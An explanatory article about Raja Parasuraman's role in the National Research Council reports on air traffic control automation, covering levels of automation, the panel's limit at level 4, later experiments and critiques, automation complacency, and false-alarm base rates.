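# Raja Parasuraman and the National Research Council studies of air traffic control automation, 1994 to 1998

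## The panel, its two reports and Parasuraman's part in them

Between 1994 and 1998, a panel of the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on scientific questions, studied how much of air traffic control should be automated and what work would remain for human controllers. *Flight to the Future* (1997), its first report, described the existing system, and *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) assessed proposals to automate it further. One of the panel's sixteen members was Raja Parasuraman (1950–2015), a psychologist who studied how well people keep their attention on machines that mostly run themselves.

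### The controller's job in the mid-1990s

Several controllers handle each flight in turn. Tower controllers direct the aircraft on the taxiways and runway, radar controllers at a terminal facility guide it through the busy airspace around the airport, and en route controllers manage the airways between terminal areas. Each controller is responsible for a sector, a defined block of airspace, and issues clearances, such as permission to climb to a given altitude. When a flight leaves the sector, the controller hands it off to another controller. The required distance between aircraft has a vertical and a lateral part, and the National Research Council panel likened the protected space around each aircraft to a hockey puck. A conflict is a predicted breach of that distance.

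Controllers once wrote the details of every flight on paper strips and updated them by hand. By the mid-1990s the radar display showed each aircraft's identity and altitude beside its symbol and updated them automatically. Automated handoffs, introduced in the 1970s, replaced a spoken exchange between controllers. Many controllers distrusted them at first but accepted them once they noticed the lighter workload. Conflict alert sounded an alarm when two aircraft were heading for a loss of separation, but the controller had to decide how to respond. Nearly all of this automation gathered and displayed information or removed routine chores. Controllers still decided which aircraft to turn and when, and the National Research Council panel called the system "largely manual".

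Forecasters expected air traffic to grow, but in the most congested regions, hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller sector could add little more capacity. Smaller sectors require more handoffs and coordination, which eventually cancel the gain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the US system, had begun a large modernization program in the 1980s and split it into smaller projects in 1994 after delays. Meanwhile, a new set of tools called the Center-TRACON Automation System was being tested at several sites. The tools helped controllers schedule and space arriving aircraft, so they affected controllers' planning and judgment more directly than earlier systems had.

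### Why the panel existed

Members of the House Subcommittee on Aviation, then chaired by James Oberstar, feared that further automation would marginalize controllers. With little left to do, controllers might no longer be able to monitor the system effectively, step in when software failed, or take manual control if the automation became untrustworthy. The members suggested that the FAA ask for an independent assessment. The FAA requested and funded the study, and the Council set up the panel in fall 1994.

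Their worry matters only if automation sometimes fails, and the National Research Council panel had no doubt that it does. It cited a newly installed voice communication system in which one outage lasted as long as the total downtime the specification allowed over hundreds of years. The panel concluded that designers must assume that any system may fail somewhere, sometime, and must plan for how people will respond.

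Christopher Wickens, an experimental psychologist at the University of Illinois, chaired the group. Its members included two retired FAA controllers, a retired Delta pilot, a National Transportation Safety Board official and a political scientist who studied hazardous organizations. Three other members matter for the question of who wrote what. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had devised the ten-level scale of automation that both reports use. V. David Hopkin, a British psychologist, published a book on human factors in air traffic control in 1995. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines accordingly. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, a former military pilot, had been studying cockpit automation since 1979.

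The panel's charge had two phases. It first examined the current system and the controller's abilities and limits, then future automation and the human role in it. The same sixteen people served in both phases, and for the second they reviewed only research available through August 1997.

### What Parasuraman contributed

Parasuraman trained as an electrical engineer at Imperial College in London, then took a doctorate in psychology at Aston University in Birmingham in 1976. His thesis was on vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long watch. In *Fellow Profile*, an account of his career for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Parasuraman traced much of his early work on automation to conversations with Wiener, who visited him in Los Angeles in 1980. Grants from NASA later supported his research on automation and air traffic control. He joined the Catholic University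 of America in Washington in 1982 and was a professor of psychology there throughout the panel's work. By the time of the panel, he had also run experiments on whether people monitoring an automated system notice its failures.

That background made him an obvious choice for two chapters of the 1997 report. In the preface, Wickens and two staff members, Anne Mavor and James McGee, wrote that Parasuraman "assumed major responsibility for the chapters on automation and on workload and vigilance". They credited no other panel member with major responsibility for either chapter. But the three edited the volume themselves, and they thanked Hopkin and Sheridan for contributing to the automation chapter and Wiener for his help on automation generally. They called the report the collective product of the entire panel.

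Sheridan (1995), in *Human centered automation*, called that idea fashionable and complained that "its precise meaning is not well or commonly understood". The 1997 automation chapter begins its discussion of the phrase with the same words, and those pages probably owe more to Sheridan than to Parasuraman. But the chapter's pages on trust, false alarms and the monitoring of automation draw heavily on experiments and analyses that Parasuraman published with colleagues.

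Parasuraman joined Wickens, Mavor and McGee as an editor of the 1998 report. Wickens, who signed the preface alone this time, named him first among seven members who made significant contributions to Part I. The others were Sheridan, Tora Bikson, Robert Helmreich, Todd LaPorte, Marvin Cohen and Hopkin. Part I presents the general argument about automation, covering definitions, levels of automation, human performance and recovery from failure. The chapter on free flight, a family of proposals to give pilots and airlines more freedom over their routes, is in Part III, for which the preface has no comparable list of panel members. Parasuraman's contribution is therefore easier to trace in the general principles than in the panel's verdict on free flight, though as an editor he worked on the whole book.

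The record supports the claim that Parasuraman substantially influenced certain chapters, but it does not show which sentences or recommendations were his. His own later list of nine significant contributions to the field is consistent with this. It omits both panel reports but includes his studies of trust and complacency (relying on automation so much that one monitors it poorly and misses its failures) and a model for designing automation that he developed with Sheridan and Wickens. It also includes a later post at the Council, where he chaired the panel on human factors from 2001 to 2005, according to George Mason University's *In Memoriam* (2015).

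### What counted as automation

The 1997 automation chapter opens the argument that both reports pursue. In it, the National Research Council panel defines automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a human operator previously did, partly or fully. The panel wanted a middle ground between calling every new gadget automation and reserving the word for "intelligent" systems that make their own decisions. A new radar that only supplies better data is modernization, because it leaves the controller's job much as it was.

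Under this definition, what counts as automation changes over time. An electric starter motor was automation when drivers cranked their engines by hand, and now it is just part of the car. The definition also covers systems ranging from electronic versions of the paper strips to software that proposes decisions. Hopkin preferred to say "computer assistance" wherever the human can still intervene, and to keep "automation" for functions that usually shut the human out. The panel used "automation" for both and treated the difference as a matter of degree. It added that this wording implied no general position, "at this stage", on how much automation air traffic control should have.

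The FAA later adopted a version of the definition. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, defines automation as the "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human formerly carried out. It cites the 1998 report and a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley as sources. The FAA's definition is narrower than the panel's because it arguably excludes a tool that does part of a job under the controller's direction, which the panel counted as automation.

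### Eighteen meanings of "human-centered"

By the mid-1990s many specialists thought the remedy for badly designed automation was human-centered automation. Charles Billings had developed the phrase in work on aircraft cockpits and defined it as automation that works cooperatively with human operators toward stated objectives. The 1997 chapter shows that designers run into trouble when they try to apply this definition, even though few people would object to it.

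The National Research Council panel listed eighteen meanings that people had given the phrase. Some concern who is in charge, either keeping the human as final authority or keeping the human in the loop, which means actively taking part in a system's decisions or control rather than only watching it. Others concern the operator's experience, such as making the job easier or more satisfying, building trust, or keeping the operator informed. Others treat the operator as something to manage, by engineering out human error or having the machine monitor the person. The panel examined many of these "seemingly innocuous objectives" and found that they were often undesirable or conflicted with each other.

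The oldest idea on the list is that designers should give people the tasks people do best and give machines the rest. The psychologist Paul Fitts set out such a division in 1951, but more than four decades later it had still not produced an effective procedure for allocating tasks. The panel also questioned whether anyone gains when designers automate whatever machines do better, then require the operator to monitor the machine and stay aware of everything it is handling.

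Keeping the operator informed is similarly difficult. People can absorb only so much, so a display of everything that might be useful makes it hard to find the item the operator needs. The panel's example was the control board at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Designers can hide information until the operator asks for it, but in an emergency the operator may forget how to ask, or may call up the wrong reading and act on it. Making the job easier can also cause problems, because an operator with little to do becomes bored or drowsy. And a system that suppresses every departure from procedure also suppresses improvisation. During the Apollo missions, ground controllers several times had to "fool the computer" with nonstandard instructions to get around faults.

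The panel was most pointed about authority. Many people feel more comfortable knowing that a human is ultimately in charge, and the panel asked whether that comfort is justified: "Humans are not known for their reliability; machines are." An operator can always shut the automation off, but that may take longer than the process allows. The best counterexample came from nuclear power, where engineers agreed early in the development of reactors that certain safety operations after a loss of coolant had to be fully automatic, because a human under stress was too slow and undependable. The industry later made it general practice to automate any safety action that must happen within 10 minutes of a major event, while the operator watches without intervening.

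The reactor example disproves the claim that a human should have final authority in every system, but it shows less about air traffic control. Reactor designers can specify in advance a small set of actions that make the plant safer, whereas a controller who loses a system still has dozens of aircraft in the air that each need somewhere to go. The panel did not take the analogy further. It held that whether a human or a machine should have final authority depends on context. Elsewhere in the chapter, it gave the standard reason for keeping people involved, which is that no designer can foresee every situation and human judgment will have to cover the rest.

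The panel also found that Billings's version of the idea would seem to forbid machines that perform complex cognitive tasks with complete autonomy, and any scheme that relieves the controller of responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. The second restriction would exclude the more ambitious forms of free flight. The panel reported this as a consequence of Billings's principles and did not endorse it. It wrote that the idea as it stood could not settle the details of particular systems. In the summary of its 1997 report, the panel added that some meanings of the idea might not even serve safe and efficient performance. It deferred a detailed treatment to the second phase.

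### The definition of 1998

In its second report, the National Research Council panel moved from listing other people's definitions to setting out its own philosophy of automation. It said designers should decide what to automate by looking for human weaknesses to compensate for and human strengths to exploit. They should develop the tools with users and human factors specialists, and test them in careful simulation experiments with real people. The tools should be introduced into the workplace gradually, with attention to training and to differences between facilities, and managers should watch early use closely and respond quickly to what they learn. The panel "strongly" argued that this philosophy should drive any further automation of air traffic control.

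Most of this definition describes a process. It leaves out final authority, job satisfaction and keeping the human in the loop, which removes many of the conflicts of 1997. The change has a precedent in the earlier chapter, where the panel remarked that a user-centered process could give a function to the machine as easily as to the person. The change also makes the definition less informative, because two design teams could follow every step of it and still disagree about whether a computer should turn an aircraft.

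Only the first clause addresses what to automate, and it comes close to the Fitts approach that the panel had judged inadequate a year earlier. This time, however, the panel had a specific list to support it. According to the National Research Council panel, controllers are weak at detecting rare and unexpected events, projecting several flight paths forward in space and time, and holding information in working memory. They also tend to see what they expect to see. They are strong at solving novel problems when they have accurate, lasting visual information, and at working out solutions with other people. A designer can use this list to help decide what to automate. Software that predicts conflicts, for instance, takes over a projection task that people do badly.

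But the first weakness on the list is in the ability a controller needs to catch an automated system's rare mistakes. A tool that projects flight paths for a controller can leave the controller watching for times when the tool is wrong. The definition includes no rule for trading one weakness against the other.

The National Research Council panel partly restored what the 1998 definition leaves out by adopting the premise that public safety requires a system in which the controller can intervene successfully when software fails, and can even assume manual control. This premise turned the subcommittee's 1994 concern into a design requirement and gave the human a firmer place than anything in the 1997 chapter. Because of it, the panel also had to take the position on levels of automation that it had postponed. It did so in its recommendations, which gave one answer for tasks with little uncertainty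 and risk and a stricter one for the rest.

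## How far a controller's decisions should be automated

Both answers refer to Sheridan's ten-level scale, on which the computer gives no help at level 1 and ignores the human at level 10. In its first report, the National Research Council panel reprinted a 1987 version of the scale, mainly to show that automation comes in degrees. The panel guessed that most people would let an alarm clock or a washing machine run at level 7 or above but would keep a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2. It saw no easy way to choose a level for complex systems.

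### One conflict at ten levels

Suppose two aircraft are converging at the same altitude and the controller has a program that works out how to separate them. The table shows what the program would do at each level. The figures of 20 degrees and 30 seconds are made up.

| Level | What the computer does | With two converging aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The controller works out a maneuver alone |
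| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists every workable climb, descent, turn and speed change |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows two: climb the first aircraft, or turn the second |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends turning the second aircraft 20 degrees right |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | Sends the turn to the cockpit once the controller agrees |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto | Sends the turn after 30 seconds unless the controller stops it |
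| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Sends the turn, then tells the controller |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Sends the turn and reports it on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Sends the turn and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Separates the aircraft without the controller |

From level 2 to level 4, the program does more of the choosing. At level 2 the controller still compares the options, but at level 4 the controller judges a single maneuver and may never see the ones the program rejected. From level 5 upward, the controller has less and less chance to stop the maneuver. If the controller is busy with another conflict and does nothing, the aircraft keeps its course at level 5 but turns at level 6. At level 7 the controller finds out after the program has issued the clearance, and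 can only correct it by issuing another.

### What the panel added in 1998

In its second report, the National Research Council panel decided that Sheridan's scale best fitted one part of the work, which it called decision and action selection: choosing what to do. It added a separate scale for information automation, in which the machine gathers, filters and combines data without choosing an action. A system's place on this scale depends on six features:

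- filtering, such as highlighting the aircraft that matter or hiding the rest
- distribution, or sending each item to the people who need it
- transformation, such as computing how soon two aircraft will meet from their positions, headings and speeds
- confidence estimates, which show how far to trust a radar position, for example
- integrity checks, which compare one sensor with another
- flexible requests, so that users can ask for information in ordinary language instead of a rigid code

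A system that is strong on all six has the highest level of information automation. A conflict probe, which predicts conflicts and shows them to the controller, can therefore rank high on information automation while its decision automation stays at level 1.

The panel also separated choosing an action from executing it, which could be manual or automatic. At levels 2 to 4, the controller can speak the clearance over the radio or send it with a single keystroke over data link, which carries digital messages to the cockpit. From level 5 upward, execution is always automatic. The panel also set an upper limit on decision automation that depends on the task's uncertainty and risk.

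Information and decisions are harder to separate than two separate scales suggest. The panel counted a program that turns time to contact into a priority score as information automation, but a controller who works down a ranked list has let the computer decide which conflict to handle first. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a NASA talk in tribute to Parasuraman, described a more extreme case, a display that shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat. If the program picks the wrong aircraft, the controller can't tell from the screen. The panel set no upper limit for information automation and asked only that it be reliable.

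The panel cautioned that its scales were qualitative and relative, and not intended as "dimensional, ordinal representations". This is hard to reconcile with the panel's upper limit on automation, because a rule against exceeding a certain level makes sense only if the levels are ordered.

### The limit at level 4

The National Research Council panel recommended high levels of information automation across the system, and high levels of decision automation for tasks with relatively little uncertainty and risk. For other tasks, the panel said decision automation "should not proceed beyond the level of suggesting a preferred decision/action alternative" (level 4).

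The panel's example of a low-risk task was the handoff, in which a computer can pass a flight to the next controller with easily predictable consequences. When a computer sends a clearance to an aircraft, the outcome also depends on the pilot, who may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction incorrectly. The turn in the table is a clearance, so under the panel's rule the program may recommend it but must leave the decision to the controller.

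The panel gave no procedure for sorting the many tasks that fall between these two. It also treated uncertainty and risk as a pair, although a task can be high in one and low in the other. The automatic reactor safety actions it had discussed in 1997 involve enormous risk but little uncertainty. This suggests that uncertainty about the consequences probably matters more in the panel's rule than the size of the danger.

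In a 1998 news release carried by ScienceBlog, Wickens explained the preference for information tools by saying that they increase the controller's situation awareness, meaning the grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, while decision tools may decrease it. According to the release, the panel also thought automated decision-making was still too primitive to be reliable. Better software should raise the limit on automation set by reliability, but the limit set by situation awareness might have to stay, because a controller whose program is nearly always right has even less reason to follow the traffic closely.

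The panel was willing to consider more automation if the design would prevent loss of vigilance, loss of situation awareness, and any decline in operational skills, teamwork and communication. The design would also have to let people counteract complacency, recover from failures and resolve the conflict if two aircraft had already lost separation. The panel gave no measure for any of these conditions. No design could guarantee prevention in the literal sense, and if the word is read less strictly, regulators have to decide how much loss is acceptable.

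The report is also inconsistent about where these conditions begin. In Chapter 10 they apply to automation "above this level", but in the summary they apply "at or above this level". The difference matters because the National Research Council panel wanted developers to give priority to decision aids for resolving conflicts. A program that recommends one turn must meet every condition under the summary's wording, but needs no special justification under the chapter's. The chapter is probably the better guide to the panel's position, since the summary refers readers to it for the full set of recommendations.

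### Why the controller should carry out the suggestion

The National Research Council panel also recommended that controllers carry out an action by hand or voice when the computer narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests only one. The panel reasoned that this would encourage controllers to review the computer's recommendation. A controller who speaks a clearance has to say the call sign and the new heading, and so has a chance to notice that one of them is wrong, whereas a single keystroke sends a bad suggestion as easily as a good one.

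The recommendation of manual execution matters more than its modest wording suggests. At level 4 with one-key execution, the computer proposes a turn, the controller presses a key, and the message goes out. Level 5 can work the same way, with the keypress counting as approval. One could say that the controller sends the message at level 4 and the computer sends it at level 5, but the controller would hardly notice the difference. Without manual execution, the panel's limit excludes automatic action after a veto period but barely excludes level 5. Yet the panel only "advised" manual execution, and its three-scale model explicitly allows one-key execution at level 4.

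The panel wanted a similar safeguard in the cockpit. It recommended that the pilot should have to choose to load any data link message affecting control of the aircraft into the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. If both safeguards were in place, two people would have to act deliberately before a computer's suggestion could change an aircraft's path.

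### Four functions instead of three scales

Two years later, three members of the panel, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, turned its scheme into a general model for automated systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) distinguished four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. For the two converging aircraft, the functions are tracking them by radar, predicting that they will come too close, choosing the turn and transmitting it.

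The new model split the 1998 information scale in two, so that collecting data and drawing a prediction from them became separate functions. Execution, which had been either manual or automatic, now had a range of levels like the other functions. The model also had a broader purpose than the 1998 limit, which was advice about one occupation. Parasuraman and colleagues offered "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far. That was a bold claim, because the model was derived from scales that the panel had called qualitative, and much of the later dispute is about whether the model provides such a basis.

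### What the experiments show

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis that is the most direct attempt to test the model with pooled data. They combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level, took over a later function in the sequence, or both. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated conditions that did not differ significantly as ties. They then computed Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

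Performance tended to be better with more automation while the machine worked (an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but worse when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine). Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Workload and situation awareness both tended to fall as automation increased, with average taus of −0.24 and −0.29, though results differed between experiments.

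The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automated information analysis with automated action selection, where the average was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second average is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both.

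The meta-analysis supports the panel's separation of information from decisions better than it supports the panel's limit at level 4. Onnasch and her colleagues found the break where the computer begins to help choose an action, which is level 2 on Sheridan's scale. They did not test whether anything special happens between levels 4 and 5. They also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. Where manual recovery matters, they advised keeping people involved to some extent in both choosing and carrying out actions. This is close to the panel's advice, but they did not specify a level.

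An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which Wickens described in the same talk, shows the trade-off in a single task. Some participants steered manually, some followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked perfectly for six trials, but on the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the path into a table. Participants with the autopilot had performed best in the routine trials but performed worst when it failed. The line had also helped in routine trials, and its failure did little harm to performance. The experiment tested nothing between guidance and full automatic control, so it cannot show where between them a limit belongs.

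In a second experiment, closer to the controller's job, Fitri Trapsilawati, a doctoral researcher in Singapore, tested 48 people with air traffic control experience on a program that recommended maneuvers, which they could accept or reject. After a period of perfect advice, the program recommended a maneuver that would cause a conflict with another aircraft. Performance dropped on this first failure, so leaving the final choice to a human was not enough to prevent the drop. It was much smaller for the half of the participants who also had a display of the aircraft's vertical positions, which Wickens attributed to better situation awareness. The result supports the panel's approach of automating decisions cautiously and information generously, although the experiment did not test the failure of an information tool.

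### Objections from complex workplaces

The most damaging criticism of this evidence, made by Jamieson and Skraaning in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. With more automation, routine performance got worse in one of these four, improved in another, and showed no relation in the remaining two. One of those two was an experiment by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, published in 2005, with en route controllers as participants. It contributed a zero on all six measures in the meta-analysis.

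Jamieson and Skraaning added results from their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. As the automation of procedures increased across four levels, routine performance and workload showed no trend, but situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the 1998 panel feared. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that levels of automation might predict how students perform simple tasks after a few hours of training, but that there was little evidence for applying those predictions to complex work.

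Their criticism weakens the claim that the model predicts professional performance, but does not show that professionals recover well from failures. Of the five professional or military studies in their comparison, only Metzger and Parasuraman's measured what happened when people had to take over. In a later exchange, Wickens and colleagues argued that null results neither confirm nor disprove the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning saw no reason to dismiss such results and suspected that the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory. Running a few more failure trials with working controllers would do more to settle the disagreement than pooling student data again.

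### Whether levels help designers

Some critics would reject the scale even if its predictions were accurate. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized every method that, like Fitts's, divides tasks according to what people and machines each do better. The first half of their title stands for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills, so a designer cannot hand part of a job to a computer and expect the rest to stay the same. A controller who receives suggestions all day now has the job of checking a computer's solutions, which may call for different skills than solving conflicts. Dekker and Woods thought it more pressing to ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

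Parasuraman and colleagues had started from a similar premise, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In 2008 they replied that their critics had caricatured the model and made factual errors about it. Both sides accepted that automation changes the job, but they disagreed about how to respond. The 1998 panel tried to account for such changes with conditions on skills, awareness and teamwork, while Dekker and Woods thought that no refinement of the division of labor would be enough.

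David Kaber of North Carolina State University reviewed the problems with levels of automation in the opening article of a journal issue on the subject. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the criticisms he noted include that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome and do not address the right design question. In air traffic control, for example, the controller issues the clearance at level 4, but the scale does not determine how to divide the blame if the program's suggestion was wrong and the controller had seconds to check it.

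Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the framework and make it more detailed. He thought researchers should be reluctant to discard it before they had a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the lack of an alternative is no reason to rely on a model that predicts poorly. They also pointed out that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of cockpit automation, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single scale. They gave another example from a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone was finding levels of automation useful and nobody said yes.

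Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that both simplifying and elaborating the model could address "some of Kaber's concerns" about its use in design. The robotic arm experiment shows how a simpler version might help. A designer can ask whether a tool helps people understand a situation or tells them what to do, without deciding whether it belongs at level 4 or 5. The simpler version loses much of the precision that made the ten levels attractive. Sheridan might not have minded that loss, because he remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

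Regulators have reason to want more detail than either version provides. Kaliardos (2022), writing as an FAA employee in *Enough Fluff*, said that the agency does not use automation categories when it approves aircraft designs, because they hide important detail. Specialists instead examine potentially hundreds of functions, looking at how each one works and what the design assumes about the human operator. The agency's plans for air taxis do use categories, which progress from a human "within" the loop to one "on" it and then "over" it. Kaliardos objected that "on the loop" could describe almost anything, including how pilots already fly.

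Kaliardos accepted that categories can help describe systems and organize research. The panel used its scale for a more demanding purpose, which was to tell designers where to stop automating. A rating of 4 omits things a regulator would need to know about the conflict program to make that decision, including how long the controller has to judge the suggested turn and whether the display shows other traffic the turn might affect.

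## Whether a controller who monitors automation notices its failures

Under the panel's limit at level 4, a person decides whether to act on the computer's suggestion, but this only helps if that person notices when the suggestion is wrong. Most of Parasuraman's experiments on whether people notice automation failures tested people using a computer flight simulation rather than air traffic controllers.

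### Why watching is hard work

The longer people watch for rare signals, the more they miss and the more slowly they react to the rest. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and most of it sets in within 30 minutes. In its 1997 chapter on workload and vigilance, the National Research Council panel also noted that people doing vigilance tasks report about as much mental workload as people solving problems or making decisions, disputing the belief that monitoring is easy because it is dull. Automating a task so that the controller is free to monitor may therefore replace one demanding job with another.

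The panel found few studies of vigilance in simulated air traffic control and hardly any in real control rooms. In one simulation, Thackray and Touchstone had university students monitor 16 aircraft for two hours on a console resembling a radar workstation. The students noticed every time an aircraft's altitude readout changed to a row of X's. They did worse when they had to compare readouts to find two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. They missed about 4 percent of these pairs in the first hour and 13 percent in the second, and their average time to notice the others rose from about 19 seconds to 28.

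Professionals' performance seems to decline less. Pigeau and colleagues tested 16 experienced surveillance operators from the North American air defense command at their own consoles. The operators slowed down over a watch only on the night shift, with one sector size, and for aircraft without transponders, the devices that identify an aircraft to radar.

Canadian investigators found that most controllers' errors happened in relatively simple traffic, and the panel concluded that very low workload, like very high workload, can harm performance. The Canadian counts alone are weak evidence for this, because controllers may spend more of their hours in simple traffic. The panel also saw no significant decline in controllers' vigilance within the two-hour limit on continuous work at one position. It was concerned about future software that would take over controllers' decisions.

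### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments on this problem, with 40 people, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described an experiment of the same design with 24 people in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, and it was probably one of these two. They described the participants only as adults aged 19 to 43, so the participants were probably not controllers or professional pilots.

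Each participant did three jobs on one screen. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges that a computer also monitored. When a gauge's pointer drifted out of range, the computer normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in 4 seconds. When the computer failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

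Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes. For some participants the computer caught 14 of them (87.5 percent) in each 10-minute period, and for others it caught nine (56 percent). For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

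Participants in the alternating-reliability group were catching more than 80 percent of the computer's misses after the first 40 minutes, while the detection rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also reported that when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability.

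The single-task result shows that people could see the failures. They missed them when other work competed for their attention. To explain why consistency mattered, Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of a device on first using it and keeps that view if the device always behaves the same way. On this account, people decide early how much to watch automation that performs consistently, but keep reconsidering if its performance noticeably varies.

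The constant group tracked the target and managed the fuel no better than the alternating group. This does not fit well with the explanation that the constant group had moved its attention from the gauges to those tasks. Extra attention may have been of little use on them, or people with predictable automation may have been less engaged overall.

The level of reliability made no difference either. People whose computer missed seven faults in every 10 minutes did no better than people whose computer missed two. In 1998, however, the National Research Council panel attributed complacency largely to the rarity of failures. As automation becomes more reliable, it fails less often, and a person becomes more likely to overlook a failure. The 1992 data suggest that complacency comes from consistent reliability instead. Rarity could still matter for real aviation software, which fails far less often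 than the automation these participants used, and the panel cited later experiments suggesting that very reliable automation may make the problem worse.

The panel also had evidence from real operations, though little of it came from air traffic control. A cruise ship ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed and the crew did not check their position by other means. The failure gave no obvious sign, much as the green light stayed on in the experiment. Mosier and colleagues studied reports from aviation's incident database in which they suspected overreliance on automation, and found a probable failure of monitoring in 77 percent of them. That figure is less informative than it looks, because poor monitoring is one reason an analyst would suspect overreliance.

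### Whether a missed failure proves complacency

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not show that anyone was monitoring poorly. A person cannot watch several things continuously, so the best strategy is to check each one as often as its behavior warrants. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss failures that come and go between checks. In Parasuraman's task a fault cleared itself after 10 seconds, so a participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would miss about half of the computer's failures. Moray and Inagaki wanted experimenters to show that people had checked less often than an ideal monitor would.

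They were right that a detection rate alone cannot establish complacency, but their objection does not easily explain why Parasuraman's groups differed. Participants in the constant group, whose computer missed seven faults every 10 minutes, had more reason to check the gauges than those in the alternating group, whose computer missed 4.5 on average. An ideal monitor in the constant group would have checked more often and caught at least as many faults, yet that group did worse.

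Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They agreed that the case for complacency needed evidence about attention, and they pointed to experiments that had measured it. In one, Manzey and colleagues gave people a computer aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated industrial process and recorded how much of the information needed to verify its advice each person looked up. Participants generally checked too little, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. This answers the objection directly because the experimenters compared people's checking with what the task required, not just with the outcome.

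Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. If so, controllers' long experience would give them little protection against it.

### How rare dangers produce distrust

A controller can also trust a machine too little. Pilots distrusted early versions of the cockpit systems that warn of approaching ground and other aircraft, because the systems gave so many false alarms. Engineers could fix the bugs that caused some of those alarms, but the National Research Council panel showed that even an excellent warning system will give mostly false alarms if the danger it detects is rare enough. The panel took its example from Parasuraman and colleagues' analysis of collision warnings.

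The hypothetical alarm sounds in 99.9 percent of dangerous situations (its hit rate) and in 5.9 percent of safe ones (its false alarm rate). One situation in 1,000 is dangerous (the base rate). Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a situation is dangerous once the alarm has sounded:

P(danger given alarm) = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

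= (0.999 × 0.001) ÷ [(0.999 × 0.001) + (0.059 × 0.999)]

= 0.000999 ÷ 0.05994 = 0.0167

One alarm in 60 is therefore true, with 59 false alarms for each true one. Both reports print "1 in 59", but the small difference does not affect the argument. The next table uses the same alarm and changes only how common the danger is.

| Share of situations that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are true |
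| --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 15 percent |
| 1 in 10 | 65 percent |
| 1 in 2 | 94 percent |

At the lowest base rate, raising the hit rate to 100 percent would barely change the share of alarms that are true. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise that share about as much as making the danger ten times more common, because nearly all the alarms come from the huge number of safe situations.

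Designers can raise the share of alarms that are true by making the alarm harder to trigger, but it will then miss more dangers. The panel's figures assume a fixed ability to tell danger from safety, so the standard model, in which the evidence for each follows a bell curve of the same width, gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the alarm missed 5 percent of dangers instead of 0.1 percent, its false alarm rate would fall to about 0.13 percent, and about 42 percent of its alarms would be true. Controllers would then have much better reason to trust it. But a missed conflict could end in a collision, so designers of systems such as conflict alert accept more false alarms.

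Those false alarms can slow people's responses even when people don't ignore them. In a laboratory experiment, Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to true alarms as the share of alarms that were true fell from 75 percent to 25 percent. The panel suggested telling users in advance that false alarms are inevitable when dangers are rare. That may stop a controller from concluding that the system is broken, but the controller still has to check 59 false alarms to find one conflict.

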